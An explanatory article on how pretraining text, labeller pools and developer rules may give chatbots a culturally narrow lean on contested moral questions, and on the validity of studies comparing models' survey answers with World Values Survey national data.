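# Cultural narrowness in the training and labelling of AI systems, and its effect on their answers to contested moral questions

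## How a chatbot gets its moral answers, and whose text and labels go into it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how writing tends to continue and produce new text on request. People all over the world use them, sometimes to ask moral questions such as whether to leave a marriage, what a grown child owes a parent, or whether an abortion would be wrong. The text the models learn from comes disproportionately from a few societies. Small groups of people, or other models, judge which answers are good, and a handful of companies write the rules. Critics call this cultural narrowness, and the dispute is over how much it affects the answers.

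Cultural narrowness matters most on contested moral questions, which are questions of right and wrong on which large parts of the world's population hold opposing views. Whether abortion is justifiable is a convenient example to follow through training and labelling, because pollsters have asked about it in dozens of countries for decades.

### How far national answers differ

The World Values Survey, run repeatedly since 1981, asks people to rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) publishes the raw counts. The table below uses IHSN's 2023 *World Values Survey* entries for Indonesia, Egypt and Australia, and its 2024 entry for Russia. All four belong to the survey's seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022.

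| Country | Never justifiable (1) | Upper half of the scale (6 to 10) | Always justifiable (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 81.2% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Egypt | 67.4% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Russia | 25.6% | 35.4% | 8.6% |
| Australia | 11.2% | 60.4% | 24.7% |

These counts are not weighted to match the national populations, so the decimals mean little, but the gaps are far too large for that to matter. Only one of 1,200 Egyptian respondents chose "always justifiable", which was the most common answer in Australia. The gap between Sweden and Nigeria in the previous wave was even wider. The average answer was 8.0 in Sweden (IHSN, *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6*, 2021) and 2.1 in Nigeria (IHSN, *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6*, 2021).

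Western countries also differ from one another on these questions, and their views change over time. King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* (2023) groups the scale into broader bands, and on that measure 74% of Swedes call abortion justifiable, compared with 48% of Britons. For divorce, the figures are 79% in Sweden, 64% in Britain and 38% in the United States. In 1981, 14% of Britons called abortion justifiable. Describing a chatbot's opinions as "Western" is therefore imprecise unless the description also specifies a country and a decade.

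Researchers often reduce such differences to two scales, drawn from the same survey and named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Inglehart and Welzel (2005) describe both in *Exploring the Unknown*. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional societies stress the bond between parents and children, deference to authority and absolute moral standards, and they reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies lean the other way on all of these. The second scale runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and little tolerance of out-groups such as foreigners and homosexuals, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance, well-being and quality of life. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) adds that this second scale tracks how free individuals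 are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives, which makes it useful for questions about family duty.

Many studies of chatbots plot a model on this map as if it were a country. Inglehart and Welzel found that economic factors alone account for 76% of the variation between countries on survival/self-expression values, while cultural heritage alone accounts for 53% (the two overlap heavily). On traditional/secular-rational values, heritage accounts for more than economics, 56% against 33%. A model that lands among the self-expression countries may therefore have picked up the outlook of prosperous people as much as that of Western ones. The World Values Survey, which maintains the map, is also not neutral about it, and calls the worldwide drift towards the secular, self-expressive corner an "emancipatory moral progression". Someone who agrees will not see a chatbot in that corner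 as biased, and the survey data cannot show who is right.

A looser label, WEIRD, is even more common. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, pointed out that behavioural scientists drew their samples almost entirely from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Their review of comparative evidence on moral reasoning, perception, fairness and cooperation found that people from these societies were often outliers among humans. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, a review of reporting practices in psychology, found that studies from the United States still put the WEIRD share of samples at 70% to 90%. AI researchers borrowed the word for models whose answers resemble those of WEIRD populations. The term is convenient, but it covers both a model that answers like Swedes and one that answers like Americans, even though the two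 populations differ widely on divorce. Inglehart and Welzel note that English-speaking societies, and the United States in particular, hold more traditional values than their level of wealth would predict.

### From web text to a default answer

When a user asks "Is abortion justifiable?" and gives no sign of country, religion or culture, the model gives its default answer. Several stages of training produce that answer, and a particular society's view could enter at any of them.

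Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next piece of text from what precedes it, using a vast collection of documents, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. It has no single opinion on abortion. If it is given the opening of an American newspaper column or a religious ruling, it will continue in the same vein. Because it learns which text usually follows which, the societies that write most about abortion online supply most of the arguments and vocabulary, including the framing of abortion as a clash of rights.

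Outsiders can say only roughly how lopsided the training text is, because companies rarely release it. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, a training-data audit from the research group Cohere Labs, cite earlier work showing that web-scale collections over-represent Western, English-speaking populations. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, studied chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, two widely used base models, and could establish only that the pretraining text came from the open internet. Knowing that a text is in English also doesn't show whose culture it reflects. Sahu and colleagues sorted web documents by the place they describe, and among the culturally marked English documents with an identifiable place, 18% concerned the United States, 8% India and 4% the United Kingdom.

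Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests. The classic description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired labellers, people paid to write, rate or compare answers, and had them write example replies. This step used about 13,000 prompts. A labeller given a question about abortion would have had to decide whether to take a side, set out several positions or refer the user to a doctor, and the model would have learned from that decision. The language of the data is easier to count at this stage. Ryan and colleagues ran language detection on two public fine-tuning sets and found that one was 86.9% English and the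 other 99.9%. The builders of the first set had also meant it to be in English, but other languages got in by accident, largely through a collection of conversations that users had shared.

Preference tuning follows. A labeller sees a prompt and two or more candidate answers and marks which is better. Ouyang and colleagues gathered such rankings on about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how much the labellers would probably like it. They then trained the assistant to write answers that score well. (Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the comparisons.) The usual mathematics is short. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training fits the scores so that

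$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In a hypothetical case, answer A says that abortion is for the woman to decide, and answer B says that it is wrong except to save her life. If 70% of labellers pick A, its fitted score is higher than B's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The assistant is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from its fine-tuned version. The optimal result multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. If the odds start even and $\beta = 1$, the model gives A 70% of the time, matching the labellers' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds for A are nearly 5,000 to one, so the model almost never gives B, although 30% of labellers chose it. Real training is messier, since there are countless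 possible answers and the scores are imperfect, but the harder a developer optimises, the closer the model comes to always giving the majority's answer.

The standard method treats disagreement between labellers as random noise around one stable preference, an assumption that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) spell out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. This is reasonable when the task is to pick the more accurate summary, but on abortion there is no single stable preference, or at least none that Indonesians and Australians share.

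Developers' written rules also shape a chatbot's moral answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) recounts that OpenAI gave the InstructGPT labellers detailed instructions to judge answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and revised those instructions during the project. Developers can also apply rules without labellers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model writes answers that follow a set of stated objectives, and the developer then trains the assistant to prefer those answers to unguided ones. Either way, someone has to interpret the rules. A rule that answers must be harmless does not settle whether calling abortion killing harms the reader, or whether calling it routine healthcare does. Even a rule to stay neutral on disputed matters requires a list of what is disputed, and that list would be different in Stockholm and in Cairo.

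*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about alignment, found that they all pursue much the same three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. It is often unclear who chose these, and developers rarely say which should take priority when they conflict. The objectives conflict easily on contested moral questions. For example, the reply that a devout user finds most helpful may be one that the company's guidelines class as harmful.

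### Who the labellers were

For a short period OpenAI published demographic data about its labellers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper about training models to write summaries, includes a voluntary survey of 21 of them, of whom 45% were American and 30% Filipino. For the later InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Among those who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, according to figures reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The 25 to 34 age group was prominent among them, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

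These numbers are hard to reconcile with the simplest account of labelling, in which labellers' home values pass directly into the model. Filipinos and Bangladeshis together outnumbered Americans by more than two to one, so on that account InstructGPT should have leaned towards Filipino and Bangladeshi values.

There are several reasons why the labellers' nationalities might not have shaped the model's answers. Chalkidis records that OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test that looked, among other things, at whether they agreed with the developers' own judgments. A Bangladeshi labeller who passed may have had moral views quite unlike the average Bangladeshi's. The labellers then worked to OpenAI's instructions, so their job was to apply the company's idea of a good answer. The prompts were mainly in English and came largely from early customers of OpenAI's programming interface.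 Ouyang and colleagues found that 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for brainstorming. These categories don't show how many prompts touched on abortion or divorce, but the number was probably small.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they claimed nothing broader. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is some evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but it does not extend to moral questions. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about the right behaviour.

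*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that OpenAI's early labellers agreed with each other 76% of the time and Anthropic's 63%. Both figures are second-hand, and the two companies set different tasks, so comparing them is unreliable. But labellers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. The reward models were therefore trained on a good deal of disagreement, even about everyday requests, and this disagreement was averaged as described above.

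A labelling pool can also be narrow in ways other than nationality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a study which found that language datasets and the models built on them most closely matched the judgments of people who were Western, white, college-educated and young. A Filipino graduate who works online in English for an American client may have more in common with that group than you would expect from their nationality, but the published surveys are too small to show whether this is so.

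Chalkidis used ten questions to assess the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) up to the autumn of 2025, including how each developer hires, selects and trains its labellers. The developers were mostly open about the form of the labelling task, but disclosed little about how they pick labellers or how the labellers' backgrounds might affect the data. They also disclosed less about human feedback in recent releases than in earlier ones. In 2026, Sahu and colleagues had to limit their audit to public datasets because the training data of closed models remain undocumented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk wrote in September 2026 that a preference dataset typically contains the prompt, the candidate answers and the choice, often without even an anonymous number for the labeller. The best-documented labelling pool behind a major chatbot is still one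 of about 40 people from 2022, which may not resemble today's pools.

The pool of human labellers may also be shrinking, because developers increasingly let a model judge answers instead, a practice called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues examined, only Meta's Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, and Meta kept those data private. The other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, came from different teams, but all learned from GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 could pass on what it had learned about good answers, from its training text, its labellers and OpenAI's rules, to models whose makers hired no labellers for that stage. Recruiting labellers from more countries would affect such a model only if they helped train the model that judges its answers.

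### How much culture the later data contain

Even a perfectly representative pool of labellers can judge only the material they are given. To find out how much of the material at each stage has any visible connection to a culture, Sahu and colleagues used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. Each item was marked as cultural or not, and tagged with its subject, its language and the place it concerns. They defined "cultural" broadly, to include facts about a culture, its social norms, people's preferences, stereotypes, and plain mentions of food, holidays or named people.

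In CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web pages for pretraining, 65% of documents carried some cultural mark. In Dolci Instruct, a large fine-tuning set, 12% of prompts did. The figure was 18% for UltraFeedback, a preference set in which a model supplied the judgments. It was 0.8% for OpenThoughts, which trains step-by-step reasoning. The large drop is between pretraining and the later stages. The paper describes a consistent decline from stage to stage, but in these totals the preference set is higher than the fine-tuning set.

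Part of the drop comes from a shift towards mathematics and code. Mathematics, which is rarely tied to a particular culture, makes up 42% of the fine-tuning set and 89% of the reasoning set. The paper's breakdown by subject allows a rough estimate of the shift's effect. If the fine-tuning set had the same mix of subjects as the web sample, its cultural share would rise from 12% to about 26%. If the web sample had the fine-tuning set's mix, its share would fall from 65% to about 35%. The shift therefore explains somewhere between a quarter and a little over half of the fall, depending on which calculation is used. The rest of the fall occurs within subjects, with the share dropping from 87% to 39% in the social sciences and from 88% to 49% in the humanities and arts.

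Some of that remainder may be an artefact. The tagger read whole web pages, up to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), but only the prompts from the later stages. A long page has many more chances to mention a festival or a city than a one-line request has. Sahu and colleagues also evened out the languages in the web sample by taking 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, so English makes up only about an eighth of the total, unlike in any ordinary pretraining mix. Culture is also hard to tag. When three people labelled a subset of the English items, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.27. These problems probably don't account for the whole drop from 65% to 12%, but they make its exact size unreliable.

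The audit shows that the drop in cultural content is a matter of choice. Cultural content makes up 68% of the Aya Dataset, fine-tuning data that volunteers in many countries wrote by hand, and 50% of PRISM, a preference set from a similarly international group. Both are far smaller than the standard sets. In conversations that users had with chatbots and then shared, 24% of messages had cultural content, twice the share in the main fine-tuning set.

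Picking out the cultural items and training on them is not enough to restore the balance. When Sahu and colleagues tried this on a small multilingual model, its accuracy on a test of social norms in different countries rose by only 0.2 points, and its score on a multilingual mathematics test fell by 5. Keeping all the data and attaching the tags to it worked better. In a separate comparison, a model trained with the tags scored 8 points higher on social norms than one trained on the same data without them, but a point lower on everyday cultural knowledge.

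The link to contested moral questions is indirect, because most of the culturally marked items concern knowledge, such as what a festival celebrates, and few express a view about how to live. A model could know every wedding custom in Indonesia and still answer questions about marriage the way an Australian would. But the drop does suggest that post-training gives a model few chances to learn that the right reply might depend on who is asking. When asked about abortion, the model has to extend habits it learned mostly from other material.

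### Text, labellers or developer

Three things could therefore make a chatbot's answer on abortion resemble one society's views more than another's. They call for different remedies, so it matters which of them is the cause.

If the training text causes the lean, the base model should already show it before any labelling. The lean should also shift when the question is asked in another language, or when a developer adds text from elsewhere. In that case, new labellers would help only partly, because they choose among answers from a model trained on the old text. An Egyptian labeller who sees two replies that both treat abortion as a private choice can only pick the more polite one.

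A lean that comes from labellers, by contrast, should appear or grow during preference tuning. Two pools of labellers from different societies, given the same instructions and the same candidate answers, should produce models that give different answers. Most calls for more diverse labelling rest on this explanation, but the InstructGPT figures give some reason to doubt that labellers' nationality alone explains the lean.

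The developer's choices are the hardest of the three to isolate because the company also picks the text and hires the labellers. Beyond that, it writes the rules, sets the screening test, selects the prompts and, increasingly, chooses which model acts as judge. If these narrower choices are the cause, giving the same labellers different instructions should produce a different model, and changing the labellers but not the instructions should have little effect.

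Any of these could explain why a finished chatbot calls abortion justifiable, and researchers can't tell which from a questionnaire that records its answers. Telling them apart requires comparing a base model with its tuned version, or running an experiment that changes one factor and holds the rest constant. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep GPT, Claude and Gemini closed, so outside researchers run most such experiments on smaller open models and extrapolate to the chatbots people use.

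## Questionnaire studies: models' answers set beside national surveys

The most direct way to find out whose moral views a chatbot's answers resemble is to give it a survey that people in many countries have already taken. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 studies that did this with a standard questionnaire. The common claim that chatbots have Western values comes largely from such studies. They mostly agree on the broad pattern, and the dispute is over how much anyone can learn from a model's answers to a questionnaire.

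### From a survey item to a score

The World Values Survey asks whether abortion "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". Researchers give a model the same wording and ten-point scale, usually with an instruction to reply with only a number. Most of the studies below name no country in the prompt. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) instead uses the same item to have models estimate how adults in a given country and year would have answered. This tests how accurately a model estimates public opinion, and a model could do well on it whatever answer it gives when no country is named.

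A national survey produces a distribution of answers because a thousand or more people take it and they disagree. A model gives one answer at a time, so researchers have to build a distribution for it. Researchers with enough access to the model record the probability it assigns to each option. Others ask the same question hundreds of times and count the answers, or ask it in several wordings and take the average.

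The best-known score for comparing the two comes from Anthropic. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the answers people gave in each country. Of these, 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, the score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution and the country's. If the model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$, the country gives it $q_i$, and $m_i$ is the average of the two, the score is

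$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}.$$

The expression under the square root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, the score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when no answer option has a nonzero probability in both.

The table applies this to abortion, with the ten points grouped into three bands to simplify the arithmetic. The Egyptian and Australian figures are the survey counts given earlier, with the middle band as the remainder. The model's figures are invented for illustration.

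| Answer | Egypt | Australia | Model (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never justifiable (1) | 67.4% | 11.2% | 2% |
| 2 to 5 | 25.9% | 28.4% | 18% |
| 6 to 10 | 6.7% | 60.4% | 80% |

For Australia, the two sums in the formula are 0.050 and 0.037. Their average gives a divergence of 0.044, and so a distance of 0.21 and a similarity of 0.79. For Egypt, the sums are 0.573 and 0.527, so the divergence is 0.550, the distance 0.74 and the similarity 0.26. Durmus and colleagues average the similarity scores over all the questions to get one number for each country.

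The score has two quirks that matter for moral questions. First, it penalises certainty. If the model put all its probability in the top band, its similarity to Australia would fall from 0.79 to 0.52, even though most Australians are in that band. Second, it ignores the order of the options. On the full ten-point scale, a model that always answered 9 would score 0 against a country where everyone answered 10, the same score as against a country where everyone answered 1.

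### The founding comparisons

Durmus and colleagues asked a single Anthropic model their questions in the surveys' original wording. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model had learned mainly from English text and from the preferences of North American labellers whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Some of its written principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but these were evidently not enough to remove the pattern.

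The model's answers were also far more one-sided than people's. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Americans came closest to the model, but were still far from it.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, used the World Values Survey alone but covered more of it. They asked OpenAI's GPT each question 1,000 times and compared the results on 262 variables with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with data, GPT's answers tended to be less like a country's averages the greater its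 cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of −0.70).

The same resemblance also rose with income per head and with the United Nations' Human Development Index, and both correlations were stronger, at 0.85. As on the Inglehart-Welzel map, resemblance to Western countries is therefore hard to separate from resemblance to rich ones. On two of the lesser dimensions that Atari and colleagues extracted from the data, GPT fell outside the human range.

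Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart-Welzel map among 107 countries and territories. The map needs only ten items. They cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality and abortion, plus two composite indices. Each prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey, or used one of nine variants such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and the researchers averaged the results. (GPT-3 got only the first wording.)

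GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, and GPT-4 to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. All five models leaned towards self-expression values to a similar degree, but they varied much more on the scale from traditional to secular-rational values, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. When the prompt named a country, GPT-4o's answers moved closer to that country's in 71% of cases. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applies a similar test to newer models, including GPT-5.4.

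The closest country is the United States in one study and Finland in another. The studies tested different versions of GPT, but they also asked different questions. GPT's answers resembled Americans' when averaged over 262 variables, on topics from corruption to migration, but resembled those of Nordic or Dutch people on ten items chosen because they separate countries most clearly. The United States is unusually traditional for such a wealthy country, so it makes sense that a model with generally Western answers would be less traditional than Americans, as Nordic people are, on items about God, homosexuality and abortion.

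Tao and colleagues' results are also hard to interpret because their prompt told the model to answer as an average human. The model might have given its default view or estimated what most people think. If it was estimating, an answer typical of Finland is a factual mistake, since very few people live in countries like Finland. Atari and colleagues found some evidence of such mistakes. When they asked GPT how an average person might complete the sentence "I am...", it mostly suggested personal traits, as is typical of WEIRD respondents, and rarely family roles.

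### Newer models and larger panels

Almost every later panel of models has also leaned towards self-expression. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise of Tao and colleagues on twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten models answered enough items to be placed on the map, and all ten were in the self-expression half. Their average position was 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues reported. Most of the twelve are small or date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only recent large model.

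*The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 of the most advanced models. Most again fell in the self-expression half but were far apart, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who summarised the results. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's civic and moral judgments with the World and European Values Surveys and found the closest match in WEIRD countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) used a different set of cultural scales and found that the default answers of eight leading models resembled those of the United States more than those of any other country tested.

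The models agree much less on the other axis, which runs from traditional to secular-rational values. In Nguyen and Ahmad's panel, scores on it ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for a small Qwen model. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, were about three units apart on the map as a whole. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* lists the two best-known items on sexual morality under different axes. Homosexuality counts mainly towards self-expression, where the models agree, and abortion mainly towards secular-rational values. The models' disagreement on that axis therefore matters for questions about abortion.

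Results from the largest panel of models cast doubt on whether "Western" is the right description. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran 150,000 queries on each of 106 models and compared the results with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. They scored both on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values, such as tradition, power and self-direction. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were farther than that from even the nearest country. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range, close to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about a tenth of the survey's respondents.

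On this evidence, chatbots' answers do not resemble those of any nation, although they are closer to some than to others. Part of the gap may come from how the answers were collected and compared. The people answered a survey, while the models responded to 625 scenarios the researchers designed, and any mismatch in converting the two to a common scale would shift all the models in the same direction.

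A model's resemblance to a country may also come from a tendency to pick middling answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had models answer on behalf of different countries and found that the results clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. A model that answers this way will look most like the countries whose averages are also near the middle. This can't explain the self-expression findings, where models are well away from the centre, but it is a reason to look at the answers to particular questions before trusting an overall resemblance.

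### Abortion, divorce and homosexuality taken separately

The clearest case of a model being more permissive than the United States concerns homosexuality. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini all rated it 10 ("always justifiable") every time. A national average reaches 10 only if every respondent picks 10, so these models' ratings are above the average of any country where someone picked a lower number, including the United States and Sweden.

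Durmus and colleagues found something similar on sex between unmarried adults. About 31% of Americans call it morally unacceptable, but the researchers' model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%. The gap arose mainly because the model avoided the question, so it doesn't show that the model approved. The model gave a probability of 67% to the survey option "depends on the situation", and its written reply added that, as an AI, it did not make moral judgments.

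Not all models give permissive answers. *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson, 2026), describes a benchmark built at Google and tested on PaLM, the company's predecessor to Gemini. PaLM's answers on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and farthest from those of the Netherlands. GPT-4o, by contrast, was close to the Netherlands on the cultural map, although its position there is based on ten items, while the PaLM comparison is based on one.

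The evidence is weakest on abortion. Of the ten questions Nguyen and Ahmad used, the one on abortion drew the least consistent answers. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer it in all 30 wordings they tried, and also refused the homosexuality item. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that models are most likely to refuse the items that separate countries most clearly. An average over the remaining items is therefore weak evidence of how models answer contested moral questions.

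Divorce is not among the ten map items, so a model's position on the map is only indirect evidence of its view of divorce. People with secular-rational values tend to accept divorce, but it is risky to assume the same of a model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this kind of inference by grouping countries on some of six cultural dimensions and checking whether the groups matched those obtained from all six. With only one or two dimensions, the match was about as poor as chance, both in the real national data and in models' answers for those countries. A model that answers like a Finn about homosexuality might therefore answer unlike a Finn about divorce or what children owe their parents.

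### How much the form of the question matters

The most serious objection to questionnaire studies is that a model's answer may depend more on the questionnaire than on anything stable in the model. Khan and colleagues gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied only the order of the options, which ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of the option. These trivial changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

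That result seriously weakens any claim that a model is closer to Canada than to Britain. It does less damage to the broad pattern, because Khan and colleagues measured how far the answers moved but did not check whether the nearest group of countries changed. They write that their work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid".

Models favour answer options in particular positions, very strongly in some settings. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this bias. It cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the same position up to 92% of the time, whatever option was there. It also cites a study of 43 models by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in which the answers moved towards uniform randomness once the researchers had corrected for the order and labels of the options. The usual remedy is to ask each question with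 the options in every order and average the results.

Removing the neutral option from a question can produce a preference where there was none. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier reported, from forced choices between two options, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above those in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o chose a midpoint every time they offered one, but a ranking of countries appeared when they removed it. The abortion item has a similar flaw. Its ten-point scale has no exact middle, and the instruction to "reply with a number only" prevents the model from setting out both sides, as many chatbots otherwise would. The model in the GlobalOpinionQA study often answered "depends on the situation", which suggests that these restrictions could matter a lot.

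Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made the general case against forced formats in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They studied the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place people on left-right and libertarian-authoritarian scales. Most earlier researchers had forced models to pick one of the listed options. They found that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose, and that answers also changed with the method of forcing and with paraphrasing. Open-ended replies differed from all of these. Few users ask a chatbot to rate a statement, so it is unclear which of the results should count as the model's opinion.

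*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed options miss much of what a model would say freely, but defends the test by citing work by Rozado in which models' political leanings were in the same direction on many different questionnaires. This consistency is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that a model would lean the same way in conversation.

Studies conflict on whether models' questionnaire answers match their free-text answers. STONIC, a study described by Didenko and colleagues, compared models' answers on a values questionnaire with the same models' free-text responses to situations. The median rank correlation was 0.04, which is close to zero, though the calculation included only 14 models. Didenko and colleagues also cite a small check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced between the two values at stake. But Kabir and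 colleagues, whom they also cite, found that cultural leanings became stronger when models could answer freely, and Moore and colleagues found that the two formats agreed fairly well. A questionnaire may exaggerate or understate a model's lean, and nobody can tell which from the questionnaire alone.

Models' answers also depend on the task in which a question is set. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models, placing the same choice inside different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task altered answers much more than paraphrasing did. When models ranked 15 countries on subjective qualities such as "better vibes", the gap between richer and poorer countries changed by 1.9 places on average. All five models favoured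 the richer countries more when asked the bare question than on average across the tasks. These judgments concern countries rather than moral questions such as abortion, but if the same thing happens with moral questions, a bare survey item would overstate a model's Western lean in ordinary tasks.

Even the way a researcher extracts and scores the answers can change the conclusion. Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models and measured the mean squared difference between their answers and national averages. On this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. One of the models, from the French company Mistral, was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as another Western country, when it reasoned before answering and its answers were sampled at random, as is usual. The distance was 0.188, nearly three times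 the gap between Germany and Iran, when it always produced its single most probable text.

Libovický also checked whether the models' answers to different questions were linked in the way people's answers are. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for example, are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. On his measure of how much such links differ between populations, human populations in different countries score between 0.64 and 0.95. The Mistral model scored 1.62 in the same set-up that closely matched American averages, so it reproduced the averages but not the links between opinions.

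Averages are also a poor summary of a country as divided as Russia is on abortion. A model that always answered 5 could match such a country's average but the views of few people in it. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging within countries hides dissent, though their score does compare whole distributions, whereas a position on the cultural map uses only the averages. Of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail, 11 varied less in their answers than the population of any country.

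### What holds up when researchers vary the wording

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure how much of a model's apparent position is noise. They asked each question in 30 versions, with ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question, they then calculated

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}},$$

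where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of answers when nothing changes, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread across wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the spread between the average answers of different models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. The median for abortion was 1.38, the highest of the ten questions. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the earlier study by Tao and colleagues.

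The "signal" in the ratio is the difference between models, not between countries. If every model rated abortion between 7 and 9, and its rating shifted by a point or so with the wording, the ratio would be high because the models barely differ, yet all of them would be far from Nigeria's average of 2.1. The 42% therefore shows that researchers often can't tell one model from another on a single question, though they may still be able to tell a model's answers from Nigeria's average.

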